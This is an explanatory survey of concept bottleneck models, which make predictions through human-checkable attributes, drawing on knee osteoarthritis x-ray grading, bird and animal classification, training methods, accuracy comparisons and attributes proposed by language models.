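# Explaining model predictions by breaking them into checkable attributes

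## What is an explanation by checkable attributes?

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to their users. It is needed because black-box models go from an input, such as a photograph or an email, to a prediction with no intermediate step that a person can read. One response is to build a system that reaches its prediction through named properties of the input, each of which a person can check. Such a system might grade a knee as arthritic because the x-ray shows a bone spur and a narrowed gap between the bones. Anyone who can read an x-ray can check for both without knowing anything about the software.

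### One x-ray, two explanations

Doctors grade knee osteoarthritis from x-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 (no signs of disease) to 4 (end stage). They look for narrowing of the joint space, which indicates worn cartilage, bone spurs (osteophytes), and sclerosis, a hardening of the bone beneath the cartilage. The scale is ambiguous enough that experts often disagree. *Automatic Knee Osteoarthritis Diagnosis from Plain Radiographs* (Tiulpin, Thevenot and colleagues, 2017) cites three earlier studies in which agreement between readers, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.56, 0.66 and 0.67. A weighted kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and the measure counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

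Tiulpin and colleagues trained a neural network to do the grading and explained its grades with heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the regions of an image that contributed most to the output. For comparison, they adapted a standard image-recognition network to the same task. On 5,960 knees from a separate group of patients, both networks reached an agreement of 0.83 with the expert grades, but their heatmaps differed. On a grade-2 knee that both networks graded correctly, the heatmap from the researchers' own network marked the bone spurs, while the one from the standard network marked the centre of the joint.

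That is useful to know, and accuracy figures alone would not have shown it. But a heatmap shows only where something mattered, so the viewer has to work out what it was. A bright patch at the edge of the joint could reflect a bone spur, the texture of the bone or the narrow gap beside it. *Deciphering knee osteoarthritis diagnostic features with explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), a systematic review, describes a study in which some heatmaps spread beyond the joint into other tissue. The study's finding was that such tissue may play a part in diagnosis. It is equally plausible that the network had picked up something irrelevant, and the heatmap does not show which explanation is right.

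The same x-ray can instead come with a list of findings, such as "joint space narrowed, bone spur present". Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such a system from 36,369 examples in the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of patients at risk of the disease. One network estimates ten clinical findings from the image, including joint space narrowing, bone spurs and calcification. A second, much smaller network computes the grade using only those ten numbers. A radiologist who doubts the grade can check the image for the spur. If the system mistook a flaw in the image for a spur, she can set that value to zero and see what grade results.

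### The parts of such a system

An attribute is a named property of the input that a person can check without knowing the final prediction. Research papers usually call it a "concept". The attribute detector identifies which attributes the input has, and the combining rule turns the attribute values into the final prediction. Koh and colleagues write the detector as a function g and the combining rule as a function f, so the prediction for an input x is f(g(x)). They call this design a concept bottleneck model because the input affects the prediction only through the attribute scores g(x).

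The rule that combines attributes into a prediction can be very simple. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built an email classifier with six attributes, such as "time pressure" and "reply request". The classifier gives each attribute a score between −1 (absent) and +1 (present), multiplies each score by a learned weight and adds up the results. It labels the email "legitimate" if the total is positive and "fraudulent" if it is negative. Other systems use a decision tree or a fixed logical rule.

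The explanation includes the rule for combining the attributes as well as the list of attributes. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, give the example of a heart-disease model with one part that computes the risk due to age and another that computes the risk due to blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them, and the difference could be large for an old patient with high blood pressure.

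A heatmap, by contrast, is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate procedure produces it after the model has made its prediction. Any explanation, post-hoc or built in, is faithful if it accurately describes what determined the prediction, which an explanation that sounds right may fail to do. Merry and colleagues require this accuracy before they call a model explainable. They also require that the explanation use language its audience understands and meet a purpose.

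A list of attributes can also be unfaithful. In *Automatic Grading of Individual Knee Osteoarthritis Features in Plain Radiographs*, Tiulpin and Saarakkala (2019) trained networks to output an overall grade, four bone-spur grades and two joint-space grades. The output looks just like that of Koh and colleagues' system, but these networks compute all seven grades separately from the same image features. Changing a spur grade from 3 to 0 would therefore not change the overall grade.

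Some systems base their predictions only partly on checkable attributes. *Knee-xRAI* (Irfan, Khatim and colleagues, 2026) measures joint space, bone spurs and sclerosis and condenses them into 50 numbers. A classifier that uses only those numbers agrees with the expert grades at 0.63. The deployed version also uses the image directly and reaches 0.84. The measurements affect its grades, but a doctor who reads them sees only part of the basis for each grade.

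### What makes an attribute checkable

A property is checkable if two people who look at the same input, without knowing the final prediction, would usually give the same answer. If they knew the prediction, they could easily infer the attribute from it. For example, Bogani and colleagues point out that in a widely used collection of bird photographs, the attribute labels belong to the species rather than the individual picture, so a bird photographed from behind can carry the label "striped breast". Nobody could confirm that label from the photograph without first knowing the species. Requiring that people not know the prediction also excludes attributes that merely restate it, such as "looks severely arthritic".

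Some attributes are easier to check than others. Two of the researchers in Bogani and colleagues' study independently labelled bird pictures and emails from their experiments, using six attributes for each. They agreed on 90% of the labels for birds, where the attributes were things like "striped chest", and on 74% for emails, where one attribute was "time pressure". Both figures need some discounting, because two people answering yes or no at random would agree about half the time, the sample was only 20 pictures and 30 emails, and the researchers had chosen pictures in which every attribute was clearly visible. Still, one would expect less agreement on the emails, since deciding whether a phrase like "at your earliest convenience" counts as time pressure takes more judgement than deciding whether a bird has a striped chest.

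A physical attribute can still be hard to check. The grades that Tiulpin and Saarakkala predicted come from an atlas of reference images made so that doctors could assess spurs and narrowing separately, but agreement between readers is only moderate. Irfan and colleagues had two orthopaedic specialists review their attribute labels but did not measure how often the two agreed, so it is unknown how checkable those labels are.

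An attribute such as "is demeaning" is further along the range. Suppose a patient tells a nurse, "You're quite clever, for a nurse." Two readers can agree on the words, the speaker and the tone, and still disagree about whether the remark was demeaning, because the answer depends partly on what respect requires. Calling the remark demeaning is a value-laden judgement, which means it evaluates the remark as well as describing it. "Offensive", "unfair" and "in breach of the rule" also express value-laden judgements. A tighter definition of "time pressure", such as "names a deadline within two days", can remove much of the disagreement about that attribute. Redefining "demeaning" as "contains a word from this list of slurs" would also give readers something they can check, but they would be checking a different property.

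Early researchers mixed the two kinds freely. Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009), in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, trained detectors for 65 attributes of faces, including both "Eyeglasses" and "Attractive Woman". They showed each picture to three paid online workers and kept a label only if all three agreed. This was a rough test of checkability, but it applied to single pictures, so an attribute on which people often disagreed could stay on the list as long as all three workers agreed on enough pictures. The disputed pictures were dropped from the data. The resulting detector for "Attractive Woman" was right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 64% for "Wavy Hair". A detector's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that an attribute is checkable, because the detector may only be reproducing the answers of people who happened to agree.

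### Three meanings of "decomposing a prediction"

Researchers use "decomposing a prediction" to mean three different things. One is dividing the credit for a prediction among parts of the input, such as the pixels of an x-ray or the words of a film review. Heatmaps and lists of influential words do this.

Another kind of explanation divides the credit for a prediction among internal parts of the network. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) take a trained image classifier and a single picture, switch off a random tenth of the network's 2,306 filters (small pattern-matching units), and record how far the correct answer is ahead of the strongest alternative. They repeat this 50,000 times with different random sets, then use linear regression to estimate how much each filter contributed to the prediction. These estimates predict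 fairly well what happens when the researchers switch off new combinations of filters, and engineers can use them to repair particular errors. They are of little use to a radiologist, because a filter's number in the network doesn't correspond to anything she could look for in the x-ray.

The third approach, the subject here, divides the prediction among named attributes. Each attribute is a statement about the input, such as "there is a bone spur", that can be true or false regardless of what the network computed. A pixel or a filter can influence the prediction, but it isn't a statement about the knee, so it can't be true or false.

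### History before 2020

People wanted to trace a computer's conclusions back to reasons they could read long before modern machine learning. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a research program for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had contributed to a diagnosis. Systems that learned to detect attributes in raw images and then predicted from those attributes appeared in 2009, though they were built mainly for purposes other than explanation.

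Kumar and colleagues compared photographs trait by trait to decide whether two of them showed the same person, because pose and lighting change the pixels a lot but have little effect on traits such as age or eyebrow shape. This cut the error rate on a standard test by about 24% relative to the best earlier method. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They described 50 kinds of animal by 85 attributes, such as shape and colour, and learned to detect the attributes from pictures of other animals. They could then recognise a new kind of animal from a description of its attributes alone.

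End-to-end neural networks, which learn to predict the answer directly from pixels, soon became more accurate than these methods. Koh and colleagues write that this made it seem as if there were a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Attributes remained popular mainly for tasks with few or no training examples. Around 2018, they began to return in systems for particular tasks, including diagnosing retinal disease and answering questions about images. In 2020, Koh and colleagues introduced a general method for converting an ordinary network into one that predicts through attributes, with accuracy close to that of the original.

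### Explanation and quality control

People want checkable attributes for explanation, which means finding out why the system made a prediction, and for quality control, which means catching predictions that are wrong. A system can do well at one and badly at the other. As Merry and colleagues put it, "A model can be inherently explainable but wrong." This is possible because explanation depends on how the attributes relate to the model, while quality control depends on how they relate to the world.

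Bogani and colleagues' email classifier shows how a faithful explanation can still mislead a reviewer. They removed the senders' addresses from the emails because a suspicious address is a strong sign of fraud and none of their six attributes covers it. If the classifier were used on real mail, a fraudster could send a calm, businesslike message from a suspicious address and ask for a reply. The classifier would correctly detect "operational tone" and "reply request" and label the email legitimate. The explanation would describe exactly how the classifier reached its label, and every attribute listed would be present in the email, so a reviewer who checked only the list would approve a fraudulent email.

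In Tiulpin and Saarakkala's networks, by contrast, the spur grades do not explain the overall grade, but a hospital could still compare the two. An overall grade of 0 contradicts a large bone spur, so a knee with both is a good reason to call in a radiologist. This check only requires the spur grades to be accurate, and their agreement with human readers ranged from 0.79 to 0.84 on 11,743 knees from a separate study. The same check would not work at every site with Irfan and colleagues' system. For spurs on the outer side of the thigh bone, the system's agreement with the specialists' labels was 0.10, barely better than chance, so most contradictions there would be errors by the spur detector.

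## How is a model made to predict through attributes?

A neural network computes its output in layers, each a row of numbers calculated from the row before. Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one of the later layers to hold one number per attribute, and by penalising the network during training when those numbers differ from the attribute values that people recorded. The layers up to and including the resized one become the attribute detector g, and the layers after it become the combining rule f.

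Each training example therefore needs an input x, its attribute values c and its outcome y. After training, the model needs only x, because the detector estimates the attributes.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the detector grades joint-space narrowing and bone spurs from 0 to 3, and the combining rule is

severity = 0.3 + 0.9 × narrowing + 0.6 × spurs

For one x-ray, the detector outputs 2 for narrowing and 1 for spurs, so the severity is 0.3 + 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.7. A radiologist judges the narrowing to be only 1 and changes that value, so the rule now gives 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.8. The detector does not run again, so the spur value stays at 1 even if the same flaw in the image distorted both readings.

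Koh and colleagues use a weighted sum like this for birds, with separate weights for each species. For x-rays, they use a small three-layer network, in which the effect of changing one attribute can depend on the values of the others.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Training adjusts a network's internal numbers to minimize a loss, a measure of error. A concept bottleneck model has two kinds of loss. L_Y measures how far the predicted outcome is from the true one, and L_C measures how far a predicted attribute is from its recorded value. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these losses. In the formulas below, i runs over the training examples and j over the attributes.

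Independent training fits each part separately, using the recorded attribute values for both:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(cᵢ), yᵢ)

g minimises Σᵢ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)

Sequential training fits g in the same way, then holds it fixed and fits f to the detector's estimates instead of the recorded values:

f minimises Σᵢ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ)

Joint training fits both parts at once:

f and g minimise Σᵢ [L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ)]

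If the detector in the invented example tends to overstate narrowing, the exaggeration carries through to the grade under independent training, because the combining rule was fitted only to radiologists' values. With sequential training, the rule can compensate by giving narrowing a smaller weight. Joint training also adjusts the detector in response to errors in the final grade, so the "narrowing" score can drift from what radiologists mean by narrowing towards whatever best predicts the grade.

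The weight λ controls how far the scores can drift from the recorded attributes. A large λ keeps them close, and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training. As λ shrinks to zero, the attribute penalty disappears, leaving a standard network. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the most accurate predictions while keeping the attributes accurate, which was 1 for x-rays and 0.01 for birds. The two values are not comparable because the tasks use different losses and different numbers of attributes. When they tried 0.01 on the x-rays, the scores matched the attributes so poorly that replacing the scores with the true attribute values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

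### Accuracy on x-rays and birds

The x-ray data cover 4,172 patients, and no patient appears in both the training and the test set. Four of the ten attributes are grades for bone spurs, four for sclerosis and two for joint-space narrowing, each at a different place in the knee. The paper's main text also mentions calcification, but according to its appendix, the researchers dropped both calcification grades and six other findings because at least 95% of the x-rays did not show them.

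The bird task uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species and 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. Its attribute labels are the species-level ones described earlier, which Koh and colleagues set by majority vote over the annotations of individual photographs.

For x-rays, accuracy is measured by root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Squaring makes large errors count for more. If a model is off by half a grade on each of two knees, the result is 0.5. If it gets one right and is off by a full grade on the other, the result is 0.71, although the average error is the same. For birds, the error is the share of photographs assigned to the wrong species.

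| Model | X-rays: root mean square error | Birds: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes, independent training | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Attributes, sequential training | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Attributes, joint training | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |
| Attributes and outcome predicted side by side | 0.425 | 0.162 |

On x-rays, the sequential and joint models beat the standard network by a small margin on the 0-to-3 grading scale. The independent model's result varied so much between training runs that it is best called a tie with the standard network. The network in the last row learns from the attribute labels but does not have to predict through them. It also beat the standard network, so much of the gain probably comes from the extra labels rather than the bottleneck.

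The x-ray data may make the attribute models look better than they are. Radiologists graded spurs and sclerosis only in patients who had reached grade 2 in at least one knee at some visit, and Koh and colleagues, following an earlier study, entered zero for everyone else. Some attribute values therefore depend on the grade that the model has to predict from them. Filling in zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees, so the researchers merged the two grades, giving a scale from 0 to 3.

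Predicting through attributes lowers accuracy on bird photographs. The detectors get only about 3% of attribute values wrong, but with 112 attributes that is three or four mistakes per photograph, which may be enough to confuse two similar species. Joint training recovers most of the lost accuracy, partly because the combining rule receives scores that can take any value. When Koh and colleagues converted these scores to probabilities between 0 and 1 before combining them, the joint model's error rose from 0.199 to 0.224.

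### When attributes save data

Attributes can also reduce the number of examples a model needs. On x-rays, the sequential model did about as well with a quarter of the data as the standard network did with all of it. Each x-ray needed ten extra labels, but it is cheaper for a doctor already grading a knee to add them than for a hospital to recruit and x-ray another patient. On birds, the joint model had only a slight advantage over the standard network when data were scarce.

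Koh and colleagues analyse a simplified case to show where such savings come from. The input consists of d numbers, the k attributes are weighted sums of those numbers plus noise of variance σ_C², and the outcome is a weighted sum of the attributes plus noise of variance σ_Y². They compare the excess error of the two models, meaning how much larger the mean squared error is than that of the best possible predictor. As the number of training examples n grows, they prove that

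excess error with attributes ÷ excess error without ≤ ((k/d) × σ_Y² + σ_C²) ÷ (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

A fitted weighted sum has an excess error of roughly the number of weights times the noise, divided by n. A standard model fits d weights against both sources of noise, which gives d(σ_C² + σ_Y²)/n. The attribute model's detector also fits d weights per attribute, but only against the attribute noise, which contributes dσ_C²/n. The model then fits only k weights against the outcome noise, which adds at most kσ_Y²/n. Dividing the attribute model's total by the standard model's gives the bound.

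For example, a model might have 100 input numbers and 10 attributes. If the outcome noise is 1 and the attribute noise is 0.1, the bound is (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. Excess error is inversely proportional to n, so the attribute model would need less than a fifth as many examples to do equally well. If the noise levels are swapped, the bound is 0.92 and the attributes may barely reduce the number of examples needed. Attributes therefore help most when there are few of them and the input determines them much more reliably than they determine the outcome.

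The bound cannot explain the loss on birds. It never exceeds 1 when there are no more attributes than input numbers, because the analysis assumes that the input affects the outcome only through the attributes and that the detector has the right mathematical form. The bound also slightly favors the attribute model, which gets a separate set of n examples for each of its two parts.

Attributes can also help when the training data contain a misleading pattern. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind of scene. They then reassigned the scenes for the test, so that a black-billed cuckoo always shown on a forest path in training now appeared in a coffee shop. The standard network got 62.7% of the test pictures wrong, and the attribute models got 48.2% to 49.6% wrong. An attribute such as a black wing belongs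 to many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training, and the background was a poor clue to it. Koh and colleagues do not expect just any set of attributes to give the same protection.

### When attributes cost accuracy

An attribute model can lose accuracy because its attribute set is incomplete or because its detectors make mistakes. An experiment by Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, helps separate the two causes. They cut the 112 bird attributes to 22, and the 85 attributes in a collection of animal photographs to 9. A strict attribute model, which rounds every score to yes or no, then named 47.9% of the birds and 68.2% of the animals correctly, compared with 64.8% and 92.5% for a black-box model.

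The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the true attribute values. With the 9 animal attributes it reached only 76.2%, so even perfect detectors would not have brought such a model near the black box. With the 22 bird attributes it reached 84.9%, far above the black box, which means most of the loss on birds came from detection errors.

That 84.9% relies on species-level labels, which can include attributes that the picture does not show. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) used the bird collection's original annotations, in which an online worker recorded what was visible in each photograph. (CUB is the collection's abbreviation.) Classifiers given all 112 recorded values but no image named the species correctly at most 37.5% of the time. This is not a strict limit, because the annotations contain mistakes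 and a yes-or-no label omits details such as the exact shade of a wing. But attribute models commonly report more than 70% on these birds, so their scores probably depend on a good deal of information that the recorded attributes do not contain.

Saralajew and colleagues then built detectors that used only small patches of the picture, 33 pixels square, so that the score for a red wing could not depend on the whole bird. Species could then be predicted from the attribute scores with only 43% accuracy, down from 72%. Some of that drop reflects worse detection, since attribute accuracy also fell, from 95.8% to 90.4%. Even so, predicting only from attributes that a person could confirm in the picture probably lowers accuracy by more than the few percentage points that Koh and colleagues' joint model lost on birds.

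### Designs since 2020

Most later designs try to recover accuracy by letting more information through the attribute layer or around it.

In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) replace each attribute's single number with a vector, which is a list of numbers. For each attribute, the network computes one vector v⁺ to represent the attribute being present and another, v⁻, to represent its being absent. From the two vectors it estimates the probability p that the attribute is present, and it passes on the mixture

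p × v⁺ + (1 − p) × v⁻

If the model gives the attribute "red wing" a probability of 0.1 and a person says the wing is red, p becomes 1 and the combining rule receives only v⁺. Training minimises a weighted sum of outcome and attribute losses, as in joint training. It also replaces randomly chosen predicted probabilities with the true values, so that the combining rule learns to respond to corrections.

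The vectors vary from picture to picture, so v⁺ for "red wing" can also encode the shade of red, or anything else that helps identify the species. This recovers much of the lost accuracy. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports 76% accuracy on birds for the vector design, compared with 65% for single numbers and 80% for a black box. On a task of adding handwritten digits, where the researchers withheld attributes such as "the first digit is 6", the vector design scored 92% and single numbers scored 23%. However, a user sees only the probabilities, while the combining rule uses the whole vectors. Saralajew and colleagues found that a classifier given just the probabilities from such a model identified 69.7% of the birds, compared with 76.9% for the model itself.

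Hill and colleagues arrange attributes in a hierarchy, so that "contains vegetables" can have sub-attributes such as "contains onions" and "contains carrots". The vector for a parent attribute's presence is a sum of its sub-attributes' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. A user can correct either level, and confirming "contains onions" also confirms "contains vegetables". The hierarchy adds detail without improving accuracy. The hierarchical model scored 74% on birds, two points below the ordinary vector design.

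Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, take the opposite approach and limit what the attribute layer can carry. They use mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Where X is the input, Z the network's internal representation of it, C the attribute scores and Y the outcome, training maximises

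I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β × I(X;C)

The last term, weighted by the constant β, penalises attribute scores for containing information about the input, while the other two reward scores that reflect the network's representation and predict the outcome. Adding the penalty raised a jointly trained model's accuracy from 70.8% to 72.7% on birds and from 79.7% to 86.0% on aPY, a collection of object photographs, where the black box scored 86.6%. On animals, the penalty changed accuracy by about a percentage point or less in either direction for nearly every model tested.

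Another option is a residual channel, which sends extra information to the combining rule alongside the attributes. The Knee-xRAI system does something similar by using the image directly. Marcou and colleagues added 20 unnamed yes-or-no variables, which raised accuracy with the reduced attribute lists from 47.9% to 68.2% on birds and from 68.2% to 91.8% on animals. Their model also learns how the unnamed variables vary with the attributes, so correcting an attribute shifts the variables related to it. However, a large residual channel can make the attributes almost irrelevant. With 500 unnamed variables, correcting attributes barely changed the predictions unless training had also penalised errors that remained after every attribute was set to its true value.

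Some designs use a black-box model as a teacher. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) begin with a large pool of recurring patterns that a separate network has extracted from the internal signals of an image or text model. In each round, they find the inputs where the attribute model differs most from the teacher and add the pattern that best accounts for the difference. The finished model uses the patterns in the order they were selected and can predict from any number of them, so it can stop early on an easy picture. Its accuracy stays close to the teacher's on six image and two text collections. But the patterns get their names only after selection, so someone still has to check that each name fits.

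### The accuracy gap in 2026

How much accuracy a model still loses by predicting through attributes depends on the task and the networks involved. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested attribute models on ImageNet100, which has 100 classes of everyday objects and animals, and on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. It also used a teacher, in this case a simple classifier working directly from the image features, and trained the attribute model to match the teacher's outputs. The table compares accuracy within each study.

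| Task | Study | Without attributes | Basic attribute model | Later design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Koh and colleagues | 82.5% | 75.7–80.1% | – |
| Birds | Galliamov and colleagues | 91.9% | 63.9–70.8% | 77.8% (information limit) |
| Birds | Hill and colleagues | 80% | 65% | 76% (vectors) |
| Birds | Marcou and colleagues | 68.6% | 69.6% | 71.8% (residual channel) |
| Animals | Galliamov and colleagues | 89.3% | 83.6–87.6% | 88.6% (information limit) |
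| Animals | Marcou and colleagues | 92.9% | 92.3% | 92.8% (residual channel) |
| ImageNet100 | Tapli and colleagues | 91.3% | 82.3% | 85.5% (teacher) |
| Places365 | Tapli and colleagues | 47.3% | 33.6% | 35.4% (teacher) |

Attribute models are now almost as accurate as black boxes at classifying animals. On birds, results range from attribute models trailing by 14 percentage points to beating the black box, and much of that variation comes from how accurate the black box is. The attribute models in Marcou and colleagues' study beat a network that got nearly a third of the birds wrong, while the best one in Galliamov and colleagues' study was much less accurate than a network that got 8% wrong. The second comparison is more relevant to someone choosing between an attribute model and the best available alternative.

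Better components also narrow the gap. The ImageNet100 figures in the table come from an older image network, ResNet-50, with attribute scores from SAIL, a model that rates how well a phrase matches a picture. When Tapli and colleagues kept ResNet-50 but used attribute scores from another model, SigLIP, the gap shrank from about six points to about one. With the strongest image network they tried, the gap was less than half a point (96.1% against 96.6%).

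A small gap can be misleading, though. In many recent designs, the detector and the combining rule are both linear, so they only multiply by weights and add. If the detector multiplies the image features by a table of weights W₁ and the combining rule multiplies the result by another table W₂, the whole model is equivalent to multiplying by the single table W₂W₁. With enough attributes, training can make that table almost anything, whatever the attributes are called. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the attributes with random strings of letters, a linear model still scored over 85% on ImageNet100.

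Adding a non-linear step to the detector made the choice of attributes matter. Nonsense attributes then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, though it remained near 60% on a task with 100 classes. *Clarity* (2026) compared a range of designs and likewise found that high accuracy often came with less accurate attributes.

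## Where do the attributes come from, and are they detected correctly?

To train an attribute detector, someone must first choose the attributes and record which ones each training example has. The work grows with the number of attributes, and for x-rays it requires a specialist. Few collections have such labels, so researchers keep reusing the same ones. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) surveyed 123 papers on concept bottleneck models and found that 72 used the collection of 200 bird species. They judged that eight of the ten most popular collections include subjective attributes.

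A cheaper option is to have other AI models choose the attributes and label the examples.

### Attributes proposed by a language model

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that requires only pictures sorted into classes such as "cat" and "truck". The method prompts GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to list the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, this produced 177 candidate attributes, which five filters cut to 142.

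| Reason for removal | Number removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a cat", "vehicle" |
| Too similar to another attribute | 10 | "4 wheels" (duplicates "four wheels") |
| Poor match with the training pictures | 7 | "legs", "passengers" |
| Detector failed to learn it | 5 | "a wheel", "a coffee mug" |

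The fourth filter uses CLIP, a model that rates how well a phrase fits a picture. CLIP also takes the place of the human labeller. It scores every training picture against every attribute, and the system then learns detectors whose scores rise and fall with CLIP's. For one attribute, let p be the list of CLIP's scores across the training pictures and q the list of the detector's scores, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training maximises

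(q³ · p³) ÷ (‖q³‖ × ‖p³‖)

where the cube applies to each number in the list. The value is 1 when the two lists match perfectly, and cubing gives most weight to the pictures that fit the phrase best. The fifth filter drops an attribute if this value is below 0.45 on pictures held back from training. Finally, the system fits a combining rule that uses only about 25 to 35 attributes per class, which keeps the explanations short.

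The resulting model classified 74.3% of the birds correctly without using any attribute labels, compared with 76.7% for a standard network. But the filters removed some attributes that clearly matter for CIFAR-10, such as legs for horses and wheels for cars. CLIP and the detectors probably could not pick them out in such small pictures. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the attribute list is sensible. It was 86.3% with all the filters and 86.6% with none, even though the three largest weights for "automobile" in the unfiltered model were for "cars", "car" and "a car".

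To test whether the detectors match their names, Oikarinen and colleagues showed online workers the ten highest-scoring pictures for each of 4,505 attributes. The workers agreed that the name fitted the pictures in 76.4% of ratings, compared with 65.2% for the internal units of an ordinary network, which an automatic procedure had named. The test is lenient because a detector for "a hat" could be right about its ten highest-scoring pictures and wrong about many of the rest.

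Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, had GPT-3 write 500 sentences about each class. A second language model split the sentences into short phrases, and a program deleted any class names. From the set S of phrases for a class, the system selects a smaller set C, usually of 50, that maximises

α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum adds up D(c) over the selected phrases. D(c) is high if a phrase fits the pictures of only a few classes, so this term favours distinctive phrases. The second sum takes every candidate phrase c₁ in S and adds up its similarity φ to the closest selected phrase c₂, which favours variety. The weights α and β set the balance between the two terms. The system adds one phrase at a time, choosing the one that raises the total most.

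The system then uses CLIP's scores directly as the attribute values, so there is no detector to train. The combining rule starts with higher weights between each class and the phrases that GPT-3 wrote about it, which helps when examples are scarce. With one training picture per class, the system averaged 63.4% accuracy across 11 image collections, compared with 51.7% for a simple classifier using CLIP's image features. With all the training data, the simple classifier did slightly better, at 87.4% compared with 85.7%.

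The attributes did badly in a stricter test. Annotators looked at the ten pictures that CLIP matched most strongly to each attribute, and on average they found the attribute in only 14.1% of them. Randomly selected phrases did better, at 22.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that their method selects more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match. Some phrases describe things a photograph can't show. Two of the top three attributes for the Barberton daisy were that it is named after a city and that its scientific name is *Taraxacum officinale*, which is the dandelion's name.

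*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies a similar method to chest x-rays. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, proposes the attributes, and a version of CLIP trained on medical images scores each x-ray for them. For each attribute, the system sorts the scores into two clusters and treats one as "present" and the other as "absent". Clustering always produces two groups, even if none of the x-rays shows the attribute, so some labels could be meaningless. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human labels for medical images where such labels exist.

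### Captions and example parts

Two designs from 2026 try to make it easier to see what an attribute means to the model.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) bases each prediction on written descriptions of the picture. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, usually writes five descriptions of each picture, covering properties such as colour, shape and texture. A program replaces the names of classes and broader categories with a neutral phrase such as "the object". A text classifier, which never receives the picture, then scores the classes from each description, and the system averages the scores.

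In this design, the researchers identify the attributes after training instead of fixing a list in advance. They delete phrases from the descriptions, measure how much the score for the correct class falls, and group similar phrases that had a large effect. The list of phrases is therefore a post-hoc explanation of the text classifier, but anyone can compare the descriptions with the picture. The weak point is the model that writes the descriptions, which could recognise a cardinal and mention a red crest that is outside the frame. Removing the bird's name from the description would not correct this error.

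*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) ties attributes to example image parts, called prototypes. One network cuts the picture into parts, and another matches each part to the most similar prototype. The part then takes on that prototype's attributes. A user can look through a table of all the prototypes and their attributes. If only two prototypes have the attribute "red", then "red" in this model means "looks like the first or the second". A user who finds a mislabelled prototype can change its attributes or delete it, which corrects every later prediction that would have relied on it.

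Halfway through training, the system replaces each prototype with the closest real image part so that the table contains realistic images. It still needs attribute labels, from people or from a vision-language model. A neural network still matches image parts to prototypes, and the table does not show why it found two parts similar. Saralajew and colleagues report that, on the bird photographs, the system treats the whole picture as a single part. A prototype for "red wing" is therefore a picture of a whole bird, and a match to it doesn't establish that the wing was the reason.

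### Machine labels compared with human labels

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured how well automatic labels agree with human ones on three image collections that already had attribute labels: computer-generated scenes of simple shapes, celebrity faces, and birds. Precision is the share of reported attributes that are present, and recall is the share of present attributes that the model reports.

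Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in images, produced the best labels for birds, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. For faces, the best model was LLaVA, which answers questions about images, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. CLIP did best on the simple shapes, but its precision was only 0.32 and its recall 0.30. A person could name the colours and shapes at a glance, and Debole and colleagues suspect that the models did poorly because the artificial scenes were unlike their training data. They chose LLaVA partly for its efficiency, and larger current models may do better.

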